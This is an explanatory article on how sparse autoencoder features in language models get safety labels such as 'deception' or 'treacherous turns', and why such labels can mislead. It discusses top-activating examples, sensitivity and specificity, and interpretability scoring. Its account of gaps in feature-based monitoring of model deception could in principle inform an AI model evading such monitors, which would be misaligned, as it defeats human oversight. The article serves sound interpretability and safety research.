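# Mislabelled safety features in sparse autoencoders: what top-activating examples hide and how labels are tested

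## How a dictionary feature gets a safety label

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks that researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into many parts called features. The features have no names after training, so people or other language models label them. One feature might get the label "Golden Gate Bridge" and another "coffee". Some get labels that matter for safety, such as "deception", "harmful intent" or "power-seeking". This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings.

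Labels of this kind now appear in safety assessments of leading models. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a technical and safety document) for its Claude Mythos Preview model, and the chapter on the model's internals has a section on "transgressive action" features. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, pointed to features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in the same model. Readers have to take these labels on trust unless someone has tested them.

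### From tokens to features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Halfway through the layers, the vector reflects both the token and much of the text before it. The numbers in the vector are the model's activations at that point.

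A single neuron rarely represents a single idea. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of one neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) gives superposition as one hypothesised cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. Because there are more directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere slightly with one another. This works as long as few features are active at once.

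An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted features from a model with a single layer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation vector of one token. The SAE's encoder computes an activation for each of its $F$ features:

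$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

The dot product measures how far $\mathbf{x}$ points along a direction that the SAE has learned for feature $i$, and the constant $b^{enc}_i$ shifts the threshold. The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from the active features:

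$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}$$

Each vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ contributes to the reconstruction, and $\mathbf{b}$ is an offset that stays the same for every token. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2\right]$$

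The squared difference penalises poor reconstruction. The sum, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises feature activity, which pushes the SAE to represent each token with few features. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, about 65% of which never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

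A feature survives training because it helps to rebuild activations while keeping the sparsity penalty low. Neither part of the loss depends on human concepts or on what the model writes next. Templeton and colleagues describe the objective as a proxy for interpretability, which is their actual goal. Researchers have to find out after training whether a given feature matches a word like "deception".

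### Writing the label and scoring it

To label a feature, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record each feature's activation on every token. Templeton and colleagues used The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research collections. They ranked the texts by how strongly they activated the feature, then displayed excerpts from the top 20 with the active tokens shaded. A person or a language model reads excerpts like these and writes a short description of the feature. Claude wrote most of the descriptions in their list of safety-relevant features, and people wrote the rest.

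There are millions of features, too many to read through, so researchers interested in safety search for particular ones. The main method in *Scaling Monosemanticity* was to write a prompt about a concept and see which features were most active on it. The team often used several prompts, along with contrasting ones to filter out features for punctuation or sentence form. They sometimes asked Claude to generate the prompts, for instance examples of AIs pretending to be good. This is a sensible way to search, but someone who finds a feature through a prompt about deception already has a label in mind when they read its top 20 texts.

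The usual way of scoring a label comes from work on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

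Later pipelines follow the same outline but are cheaper. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) collected activations over ten million tokens and showed a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature. They put the cost of labelling a million features at 200 US dollars. To score a label, they had a model answer yes or no, where the older method had it give a number. In detection, the model reads the label and a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a workflow in which an AI agent proposes an explanation, tests it against real activations and refines it.

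The choice of excerpts affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only top-activating examples, the labels were often concise and accurate for those examples but missed the rest of the distribution. Labels based on examples drawn evenly from all levels of activation could be too broad to mean much.

### What the label "deception" asserts

Someone who labels a feature "deception" may mean that the text involves deception whenever the feature is active, which is a claim about specificity. A reader could easily take the label to mean also that the feature is active whenever the text involves deception, which is a claim about sensitivity. Anyone who hopes to make a model more honest by turning the feature down relies on a claim about influence, namely that changing the feature's activation changes how deceptively the model behaves. Templeton and colleagues set out to establish specificity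 and influence for their features, but they left sensitivity largely open because they had no unbiased way to generate texts about a concept at scale.

Let $A$ be the feature's activation and $C$ the presence of the concept. Specificity is then $P(C\mid A>0)$ and sensitivity is $P(A>0\mid C)$. If we sort the activations into levels from weak to strong, specificity is a weighted average over the levels:

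$$P(C\mid A>0)=\sum_k P(C\mid A\in\text{level }k)\;P(A\in\text{level }k\mid A>0)$$

The top 20 texts show only what a feature responds to at its highest activation level, which usually accounts for a tiny share of the texts that activate it. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 texts in a corpus and the top 20 all concern deception. The researcher has checked 0.2% of the cases, and the feature's specificity, the share of those 10,000 texts that concern deception, could in principle be anything from 0.2% to 100%. Templeton and colleagues defend focusing on strong activations by arguing that these affect the model's behaviour most, and for a few features they scored the weaker ones too. Their defence is reasonable for explaining what a model does, but it is less applicable to a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the feature is active at all, since most of the alarms would come from weaker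 activations.

Top examples don't show a feature's sensitivity, because the ranking includes only texts on which the feature is active. A lie that leaves the feature at zero never appears. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such cases. They gave a language model 15 excerpts on which a feature was active, asked it for ten new texts with the same properties, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples. The results probably overstate how sensitive SAE features are in general,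 because the team had to leave out rare features and those that needed a long context, which removed nearly four fifths of their sample. They also measure sensitivity only to texts like the feature's own examples, whereas a broad label such as "deception" covers a much wider range of texts.

A high score does not show that a label is accurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all the strings that fit it and no others. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fit their explanations (sensitivity, called precision in the paper), and 50% of the strings on which they were active fit the explanations (specificity, called recall in the paper). Across the sample,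 the original scores correlated at only −0.1 with a combined measure of the two.

The reason is that the original score used only ten excerpts per neuron, five from the top activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron is active on "2000" and never on "2001", the label "the years 2000 and 2001" is half wrong. The error can affect the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If a share $p$ of the texts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance of that is $1-(1-p)^5$, or roughly $5p$ for small $p$. For one text in a thousand, the chance is about 0.5%. These were neurons in a small model, and SAE features tend to be easier to interpret, but the same calculation applies to any label for a rare concept when the test texts are chosen this way. Most of the concepts in safety labels are rare in web text.

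A feature's label may not describe its effect on the rest of the model. Activations, and therefore top examples and labels, come from the encoder, while the feature affects the model through its decoder direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats reading and writing as distinct operations and notes that either may be interpretable without the other. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, that made the model produce words associated with reputation, though the inputs that activated it had no simple description.

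The standard test of a feature's influence on the model's output is steering. The experimenter adds or removes the feature's direction in the residual stream, often by fixing the feature's activation at some multiple of its observed maximum, and compares the result with the model's normal output. Templeton and colleagues steered several of their safety-relevant features and reported effects consistent with the labels.

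Unlike a dictionary feature, which is labelled after it is learned, a linear probe starts with a chosen concept. The researcher collects texts with and without the concept and trains a linear classifier (in effect one direction and a threshold) to tell the model's activations on the two sets apart. Because both sets are already labelled, the researcher can measure the probe's specificity and sensitivity directly on examples held back from training, at least for texts of the same sort.

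### Polysemantic, context-bound and causally inert features

Some labels fail because the feature is polysemantic, meaning it responds to two or more unrelated concepts, and the label names only one. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, looked for such cases in public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. One feature with the automatic label "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff" in general, including in "coffin". Another, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was strongly active on a sentence about a photographer adjusting a camera to get the right exposure. Each feature follows a string of letters quite consistently, so a word or word fragment would have been a better label than the meaning that the labelling language model described. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by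 hand, so the examples show that the error occurs but not how often.

Other features are context-bound, meaning that the label holds in some kinds of text, such as fiction or news, but not in others. Top-activating examples can easily hide this, because they all come from one corpus. Templeton and colleagues' corpus contained none of the conversations between a human and an assistant that Anthropic uses to fine-tune Claude, and they warn that their examples may therefore give a poor picture of features specific to such conversations. OpenAI warned more generally that even a high-scoring neuron explanation might do very poorly on out-of-distribution text (text of a different kind from the examples), because it only describes a correlation. However, several of the Claude features were also active on matching images and on text in other languages, although the SAE's training data was text only.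 This is some evidence that labels for things like a bridge or a city hold across contexts. An equivalent check is harder to specify for deceit, which looks quite different in a film script and in an assistant's report on its own work.

A feature can also match its label perfectly and be causally inert, meaning that changing its activation does not affect the labelled behaviour. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could, in principle, respond consistently to something and have no function. In their audit of GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues swapped a neuron's activation on one prompt for its activation on another, in tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They found little or no sign that the neurons carried the concepts in their explanations. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, report a similar gap in SAEs, where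 features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects. Developers sometimes release labels before anyone has tested the features' effects. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, which introduced a public set of labelled features, mentions fine distinctions between types of behaviour among them and adds that the company had not yet verified that these features had distinct effects.

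### The "treacherous turns" feature

In writing on AI risk, a treacherous turn is when a system that behaved well while weak turns against people once it is strong enough to win. Templeton and colleagues gave this name to feature 34M/29589962, from their SAE with 34 million features, and printed five of its 20 top-activating excerpts. In one, a company that buys another uses a bait-and-switch tactic. In another, a platform wins everyone over with talk of a better world, then brings in advertising once it is dominant. In a third, a prosecutor breaks a promise after the defendant admits the charges. In a fourth, someone complains about a project that got free labour from volunteers who spread its software. In the fifth, a speaker wonders whether a woman would "skip on me as soon as things went her way".

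None of the five excerpts mentions AI. The label fairly summarizes what they have in common, but other labels would too. Each excerpt contains a clause that marks a condition as met: "once the deal is complete", "once they achieve", "after you admit", "now that people have", "as soon as". A feature that responds to that grammatical pattern could have produced the same display. The table gives four labels that the excerpts would support about equally well, one from the paper's appendix and three as illustrations.

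| Alternative label | A text that fits it and is no treacherous turn |
|---|---|
| Clauses that mark a condition as met | "Once the rain stops, we can go for a walk." |
| Doubts about someone's good faith | A voter says that a candidate has lied about their record. |
| Shifts in bargaining power | When most of the staff have joined the union, the firm agrees to talks. |
| People exposing their true goals after a triggering event (appendix) | After a car crash, a man at last tells a friend that he wants to quit his job and paint. |

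The printed evidence does not rule out these alternatives, but some may be easy to rule out with more data. Templeton and colleagues had more than five excerpts to go on, and their online viewer offers a larger random sample for each feature. Feature 34M/25499719 also has two names in the paper. It is "Developing biological weapons" in the main text and "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons" in the appendix, which is a large difference for anyone who wants to detect a model helping a weapons project. The appendix also lists a feature described as "Text expressing an opinion, argument or stance on a topic" under deception and social manipulation.

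*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports a small experiment which suggests that a label's wording can depend on the labeller. A feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, had the automatic label "AI self-disclaimer". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the feature's four highest-activating completions to two independent runs of Claude Opus 4.7, without the old label. Both runs described introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth. Two of the four completions opened with a disclaimer, so the original label also had some basis. The experiment covered only one feature and four texts, so it gives little evidence of how common such disagreement is.

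Even if the label "treacherous turns" is correct, it leaves open whether the model itself is being deceptive when the feature is active. The feature was active while Claude processed excerpts in which other people described betrayal or their fears of it. Templeton and colleagues caution against reading much into the existence of such features, since there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". A model has to represent deceit in some form to summarise a fraud trial or to refuse to write a scam email. A feature active in both cases could meet every standard of specificity for the label "deception" without indicating that the model is deceiving anyone.

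## Sampling a feature's whole activation range

The simplest way to test a label is to read texts from the feature's whole activation range and count how many fit the label. Researchers had reason to do this before they applied SAEs to large language models, because the top-activating examples of single neurons had already misled them.

### The BERT interpretability illusion

BERT is a model that Google released in 2018 to turn sentences into vectors. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked 164,246 Quora questions by how strongly they activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. The top questions asked about the meaning of songs, including one by Eric Clapton and one by Johnny Cash. Anyone labelling the neuron from this list would have written something like "song titles". When the team ranked Wikipedia passages for the same neuron, the top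 sentences reported events on particular dates, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a sample of online novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

To see whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team gathered about 625,000 sentences from four corpora (the Quora questions, two collections from Wikipedia and the novels) and showed annotators sets of ten. Each set held the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in activation space, or ten random sentences. The annotators did not know which sets were random. Two people judged each set, and both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons, 27 of the 33 for random directions and 4 of the 29 random sets. Across the four corpora, the team counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

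The top sentences for random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as those for neurons, though there is no reason to expect BERT to use a random direction. A clear theme in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction to represent that theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the corpora, each of which covers a narrow range of language. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector alone with high accuracy, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ from corpus to corpus. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along a direction often share a topic, whatever the direction represents. Some people also see patterns more readily than others. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6.

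The team also sorted each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so some neurons do follow a general pattern. But most of the trends depended on the corpus, and someone who sampled the whole range in only one corpus would not have noticed.

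A neuron in BERT's final layer has some value for every sentence, but an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, so it may respond to fewer unrelated patterns. A label based on a single corpus still carries the same risk.

### Rating texts from every level

To check an SAE feature's label, a researcher groups the tokens that activate the feature into levels by activation strength. A person or a language model then reads a sample from each level and rates how well each text fits the label. The levels can be intervals of equal width (activations from 0 to 2, from 2 to 4 and so on) or quantiles, which hold equal numbers of tokens. Strong activations are rare, so the top interval may contain only a handful of tokens, while the top tenth of tokens can include much weaker activations.

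Intervals are better for seeing how a label fares as activation weakens, but a plain average over them would give the rare strong activations too much influence. To estimate the feature's overall specificity, the researcher weights each level by its share $w_k$ of the active tokens. If $\hat p_k$ is the share of the $n_k$ sampled texts that fit the label, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat S=\sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{n_k}}$$

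With quantiles the weights are all equal, so $\hat S$ is the plain average.

Bricken and colleagues sampled this way in 2023, giving the labelling model examples from different activation quantiles. For features that stood for a fixed set of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, they could calculate from the tokens alone how specific the feature was at each activation level, and they found that specificity fell as activation weakened.

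That calculation does not work for abstract concepts. Templeton and colleagues instead wrote a rubric for how closely a text matches a label and had Claude 3 Opus apply it to about 1,000 activations for each of four features. The features were labelled the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and popular tourist attractions. Claude rated every strongly activating text as highly consistent with its label, and the ratings fell as activation weakened. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

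Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because their labels were straightforward, and none is a safety feature. Raters can easily decide whether a text mentions a bridge, but they would probably disagree more often about whether a text involves deception. A language model that applies the rubric generously could also make a vague label look specific.

Templeton and colleagues mention several possible reasons why specificity falls at weaker activations, but do not settle on one. The model may use weak activation to represent low confidence or ideas related to the main one. The SAE may have failed to separate features cleanly, or directions that are not quite at right angles may interfere. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that becomes visible only at lower activations. For a "deception" feature, the texts that activate it weakly would give some indication of the reason.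 If they were about secrecy or broken promises, the feature might represent degrees of deception, and a weak activation would still be mild evidence of it. If they were about unrelated topics, a weak activation would be closer to noise.

Allowing too few active features during training can also make an SAE's features impure. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data built from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE that allowed 11 active features per input learned them exactly, but one that allowed only five learned blends of features that tended to occur together. Training favors this blending because it gave a mean squared reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct features could only achieve 4.88 under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active features.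 If they are right, a "deception" feature could easily contain traces of whatever accompanies deception in web text, such as court cases or politics.

### A worked example

Suppose a feature labelled "deception" is active on 10,000 tokens of a corpus, and 5,000 tokens in the corpus involve deception. These made-up numbers follow the pattern that Templeton and colleagues describe. In the last two columns, the feature counts as active only at or above a given level.

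| Level | Active tokens | Mean activation | Tokens about deception | Specificity, this level and above | Sensitivity, this level and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 10 | 95 (95%) | 95% | 1.9% |
| Middling | 900 | 4 | 450 (50%) | 54.5% | 10.9% |
| Weak | 9,000 | 1 | 450 (5%) | about 10% | about 20% |

Someone who reads the top 20 texts would expect the label to be right about 95% of the time. Over all active tokens, it is right for 995 out of 10,000, or about 10%. We could also weight each token by its activation, on the view that stronger activations should count for more. Specificity is then

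$$\frac{95\times10+450\times4+450\times1}{100\times10+900\times4+9{,}000\times1}=\frac{3{,}200}{13{,}600}\approx 24\%$$

if tokens about deception have the same mean activation as the others at their level.

Rating 150 texts, 50 from each level, would be enough to show that the label is mostly wrong, because the standard error of the 10% estimate would be just under three percentage points.

Measuring sensitivity takes much more reading, because the researcher also needs to know how many tokens in the corpus involve deception. Someone has to label a sample of the corpus without regard to the feature. If one token in 2,000 involves deception, a reader has to go through about 200,000 randomly chosen tokens to find 100 examples.

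The 10% also depends on the corpus. Among the 9,995,000 tokens that do not involve deception, the feature is active on 9,005, or 0.09%. Now take a second corpus in which 1% of tokens involve deception, and suppose that the feature behaves exactly as before on both kinds of token. Its specificity there is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.199}{0.01\times0.199+0.99\times0.0009}\approx 69\%$$

The same label on the same feature goes from mostly wrong to mostly right because the concept is more common. Specificity measured on web text is therefore a poor guide to how often the label will be right in other settings, such as conversations with a customer service assistant, even if the feature is not context-bound.

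### Do only the strong activations matter?

One reply is that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most, as Templeton and colleagues argue. This is plausible for a single token, since a strong activation in the example contributes ten times as much to the reconstruction as a weak one.

But the 9,000 weak tokens account for 66% of the feature's summed activation, and the 100 strong ones for 7%. We could favour strong activations further by weighting each token by the square of its activation, which is closer to how SAE training penalises errors. If every token has the mean activation for its level, the strong tokens then account for 30% of the total, the middling ones for 43% and the weak ones for 27%. Specificity rises to 51%, still far below the 95% estimated from the top texts.

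How much weight to give weak activations depends on what later layers do with them. If later layers ignore them, only the top of the range matters. Templeton and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without much loss in reconstruction. But even if the average loss is small, removing weak activations could still affect a particular behaviour. A direct test would be to remove only the weak activations while the model runs and see whether its answers change.

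Even if the reply is correct, counting only strong activations improves specificity but lowers sensitivity. The "deception" feature then picks out only 95 of the 5,000 tokens about deception, or 1.9%, so the lack of a strong activation is poor evidence that the model is honest.

Whether an activation counts as strong also depends on the corpus. In the example, an activation of 10 is strong because few tokens in that corpus reach it. If the feature never rises above 4 in a deployed assistant's conversations, the relevant figures are those for the middling and weak levels, not the 95% figure.

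### Detection, fuzzing and frequency weighting

Rating texts from across the activation ranges of millions of features requires automatic scoring, such as detection (judging whole passages) or fuzzing (judging marked tokens). Paulo and colleagues tested both methods on more than 500 features. For each feature, they used 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, with ten of the active passages from each tenth of the activation range.

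Labels that a model wrote from top examples alone were better than the others at excluding inactive passages but worse at recognising active ones. Their accuracy also fell faster towards the weaker tenths of the activation range than that of labels based on the whole range. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on only the strongest activations would have missed this difference.

A label that names common tokens but misses the context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so it is useful to have both scores. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 labels, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.59 with detection.

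Detection over the whole range would show that the "deception" label fits the invented feature poorly. Of the top tenth of its active tokens (the 100 strong and 900 middling ones), 54.5% are about deception, compared with 5% of the rest. A perfect judge applying the label would therefore recognise only about 10% of the active passages. It would exclude essentially all the inactive ones, so its accuracy would be about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the active passages came only from the strong level, its accuracy would be 97.5%.

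Typical scores lie between these two figures. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and concludes from them that most labels are faithful. On a balanced test, however, a scorer can reach 0.75 by rejecting every inactive passage and recognising only half of the active ones. This accuracy may be enough for browsing a feature dictionary, but it is a weak basis for a safety claim about a single feature.

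A high detection score, like a high score on the older correlation test, can hide low sensitivity. Let $a$ be the share of all passages on which the feature is active, $s$ the share of active passages that fit the label, and $f$ the share of inactive passages that fit it. Then

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{s\,a}{s\,a+f\,(1-a)}$$

Paulo and colleagues put the active share at less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts. Suppose that $a=0.0001$, $s=0.9$, and one inactive passage in a thousand fits the label. Sensitivity is then only about 8%, because there are about ten times as many inactive passages that fit the label as there are active passages. Yet a random sample of 100 inactive passages has a 90% chance of containing none that fit, in which case the detection score is 0.95. Sampling more levels of activation does not help, because the missed passages all have zero activation. One known cause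 of such misses is feature absorption, in which a narrower feature activates in place of a broader one in some cases. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways of choosing the inactive examples.

Researchers often average these scores over a whole SAE. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), a research update from Google DeepMind, argue that the usual average is misleading because it counts every feature equally. Someone who types in a prompt and looks at the active features will mostly see the ones that are active often. The team therefore recommend also reporting an average in which each feature's score $s_i$ counts in proportion to its frequency $\varphi_i$:

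$$\bar s=\frac{\sum_i \varphi_i\,s_i}{\sum_i \varphi_i}$$

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary SAE in which most features each respond to a specific pair of adjacent tokens, while a few others do the rest of the reconstruction. If 9,900 features are each active on one token in 100,000 and score 0.9, and 100 features are each active on one token in ten and score 0.1, the plain average score is 0.89, but the average weighted by how often each feature is active is 0.11. In real SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, Smith and colleagues found that more frequent features tended to have lower scores.

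The weighted average describes the SAE as a whole more fairly, but it is even less informative about rare features, because a "deception" feature that is active on one token in 100,000 barely affects it. That feature's label could be entirely wrong in an SAE that scores well on either average, so the feature needs its own score.

### High scores for untrained models

A label can also predict a feature's activations well when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the original weights from before training, and others had random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. For each SAE, they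 sampled 100 features, had a version of Llama 3.1 70B label them and measured the labels' fuzzing scores.

In the largest model, the results for trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred scored near chance. The scores could therefore be used to identify features with no pattern to describe, but not to determine whether a model had learned language. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores separated trained from random versions of a one-layer model.

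A random model can have features that are easy to label because every occurrence of a token starts from the same vector, and random layers do not entirely scramble it. An SAE can then find features that activate on single tokens. Heap and colleagues give an example from the largest model before training, a feature strongly active on "trainers" in texts about tennis clubs, training simulators and running shoes. The untrained model can't distinguish these meanings, but a scorer can predict the feature's activation from the token. Similarly, a feature in a trained model that activates on the token "lie" could score highly under the label "deception".

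Heap and colleagues suggest a simple measure that would help to catch this. If $q_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t q_t\log q_t$$

is zero for a feature that is active on one token only and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, while in the random ones it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Some features in the trained version of the largest model combined high entropy with a high label score, which is what one would hope to see for an abstract concept like deception. High entropy alone is not enough, since the control also had it. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs fail to capture what a trained model has learned, only that average label scores do not show it.

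Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In one baseline, they fixed the encoder at random values, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. In another, they fixed the features' decoder directions at random values. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

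The researchers labelled 200 features from each SAE using up to 15 top-activating texts, then tested the labels on 50 texts that activated the feature to varying degrees and 50 that did not activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures). They ran this comparison only once, so a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 could be noise.

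The result is less damaging to labels than it may sound. Labels depend on the encoder, and the soft-frozen SAE had a fully trained one. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The soft-frozen directions also had more freedom than the name suggests. A unit vector with cosine similarity 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{u}+0.6\,\mathbf{v}$$

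where $\mathbf{u}$ is the random start and $\mathbf{v}$ is any unit vector at right angles to it. Training can therefore give a feature a similarity of up to 0.6 with a concept's direction, when two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The experiment does show that a good label score is compatible with a direction that is mostly random. Anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour through the feature's direction needs separate evidence, for instance from intervention scoring, which rates a feature by its effect on the output.

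Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Real activations have more structure than this data, so the percentages may not carry over. But a real SAE could plausibly lack a feature for something as rare in its training text as an AI system deceiving its users. Some feature will still be the most active on prompts about deception, and a researcher searching with those prompts may mislabel it as the deception feature.

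## Testing labels with inserted words, paraphrases and counterexamples

A label can fit nearly every text that activates a feature and still be wrong. Most web texts about deception contain words such as "lie", "trick" or "fraud", and most texts about other subjects do not. A feature that responds to these words would therefore be active on almost the same texts as one that responds to deception. Reading more of the corpus would do little to show which one a researcher has found.

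The way around this is to write texts in which the words and the concept come apart. Let $m_{11}$ be the feature's mean activation on deceptive texts that contain the words, $m_{10}$ on deceptive texts without them, $m_{01}$ on honest texts with them, and $m_{00}$ on honest texts without them. The average effects of the concept ($M$) and of the words ($W$) are

$$M=\tfrac12\left[(m_{11}-m_{01})+(m_{10}-m_{00})\right],\qquad W=\tfrac12\left[(m_{11}-m_{10})+(m_{01}-m_{00})\right]$$

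In ordinary text, deception and the words mostly occur together or not at all, so a researcher can estimate only $m_{11}$ and $m_{00}$ well. Their difference, $m_{11}-m_{00}=M+W$, is the sum of the two effects. If deceptive texts average 8 with the words and 1 without them, and honest texts average 6 with them and 0.5 without, the sum is 7.5, of which the words account for 6.25 and deception for 1.25. The sum would also be 7.5 for a feature that averaged 8 on all deceptive texts and 0.5 on all honest ones, but deception would account for all of it.

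### Inserting words into ordinary text

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses edited texts to test features that researchers might take to represent reasoning. These are not safety features, but they can be mislabelled in the same way. Models often write phrases like "wait" and "first, I need to" when they reason step by step, and a feature could respond to those phrases alone.

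The team set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text. It must not become active on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning. It must also stay active when someone rewords the reasoning but keeps the logic.

To find candidates, they took 1,000 excerpts of up to 64 tokens from a collection of written-out reasoning and 1,000 from The Pile, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each excerpt. They ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the two mean activations divided by their pooled standard deviation:

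$$d_i=\frac{\bar a_i^{\,\text{reasoning}}-\bar a_i^{\,\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

They kept up to 100 of the highest-ranked features in each of 22 configurations. These covered six open models and two reasoning datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. They tested some models at several layers, and two of the configurations were repeats that used other ranking measures.

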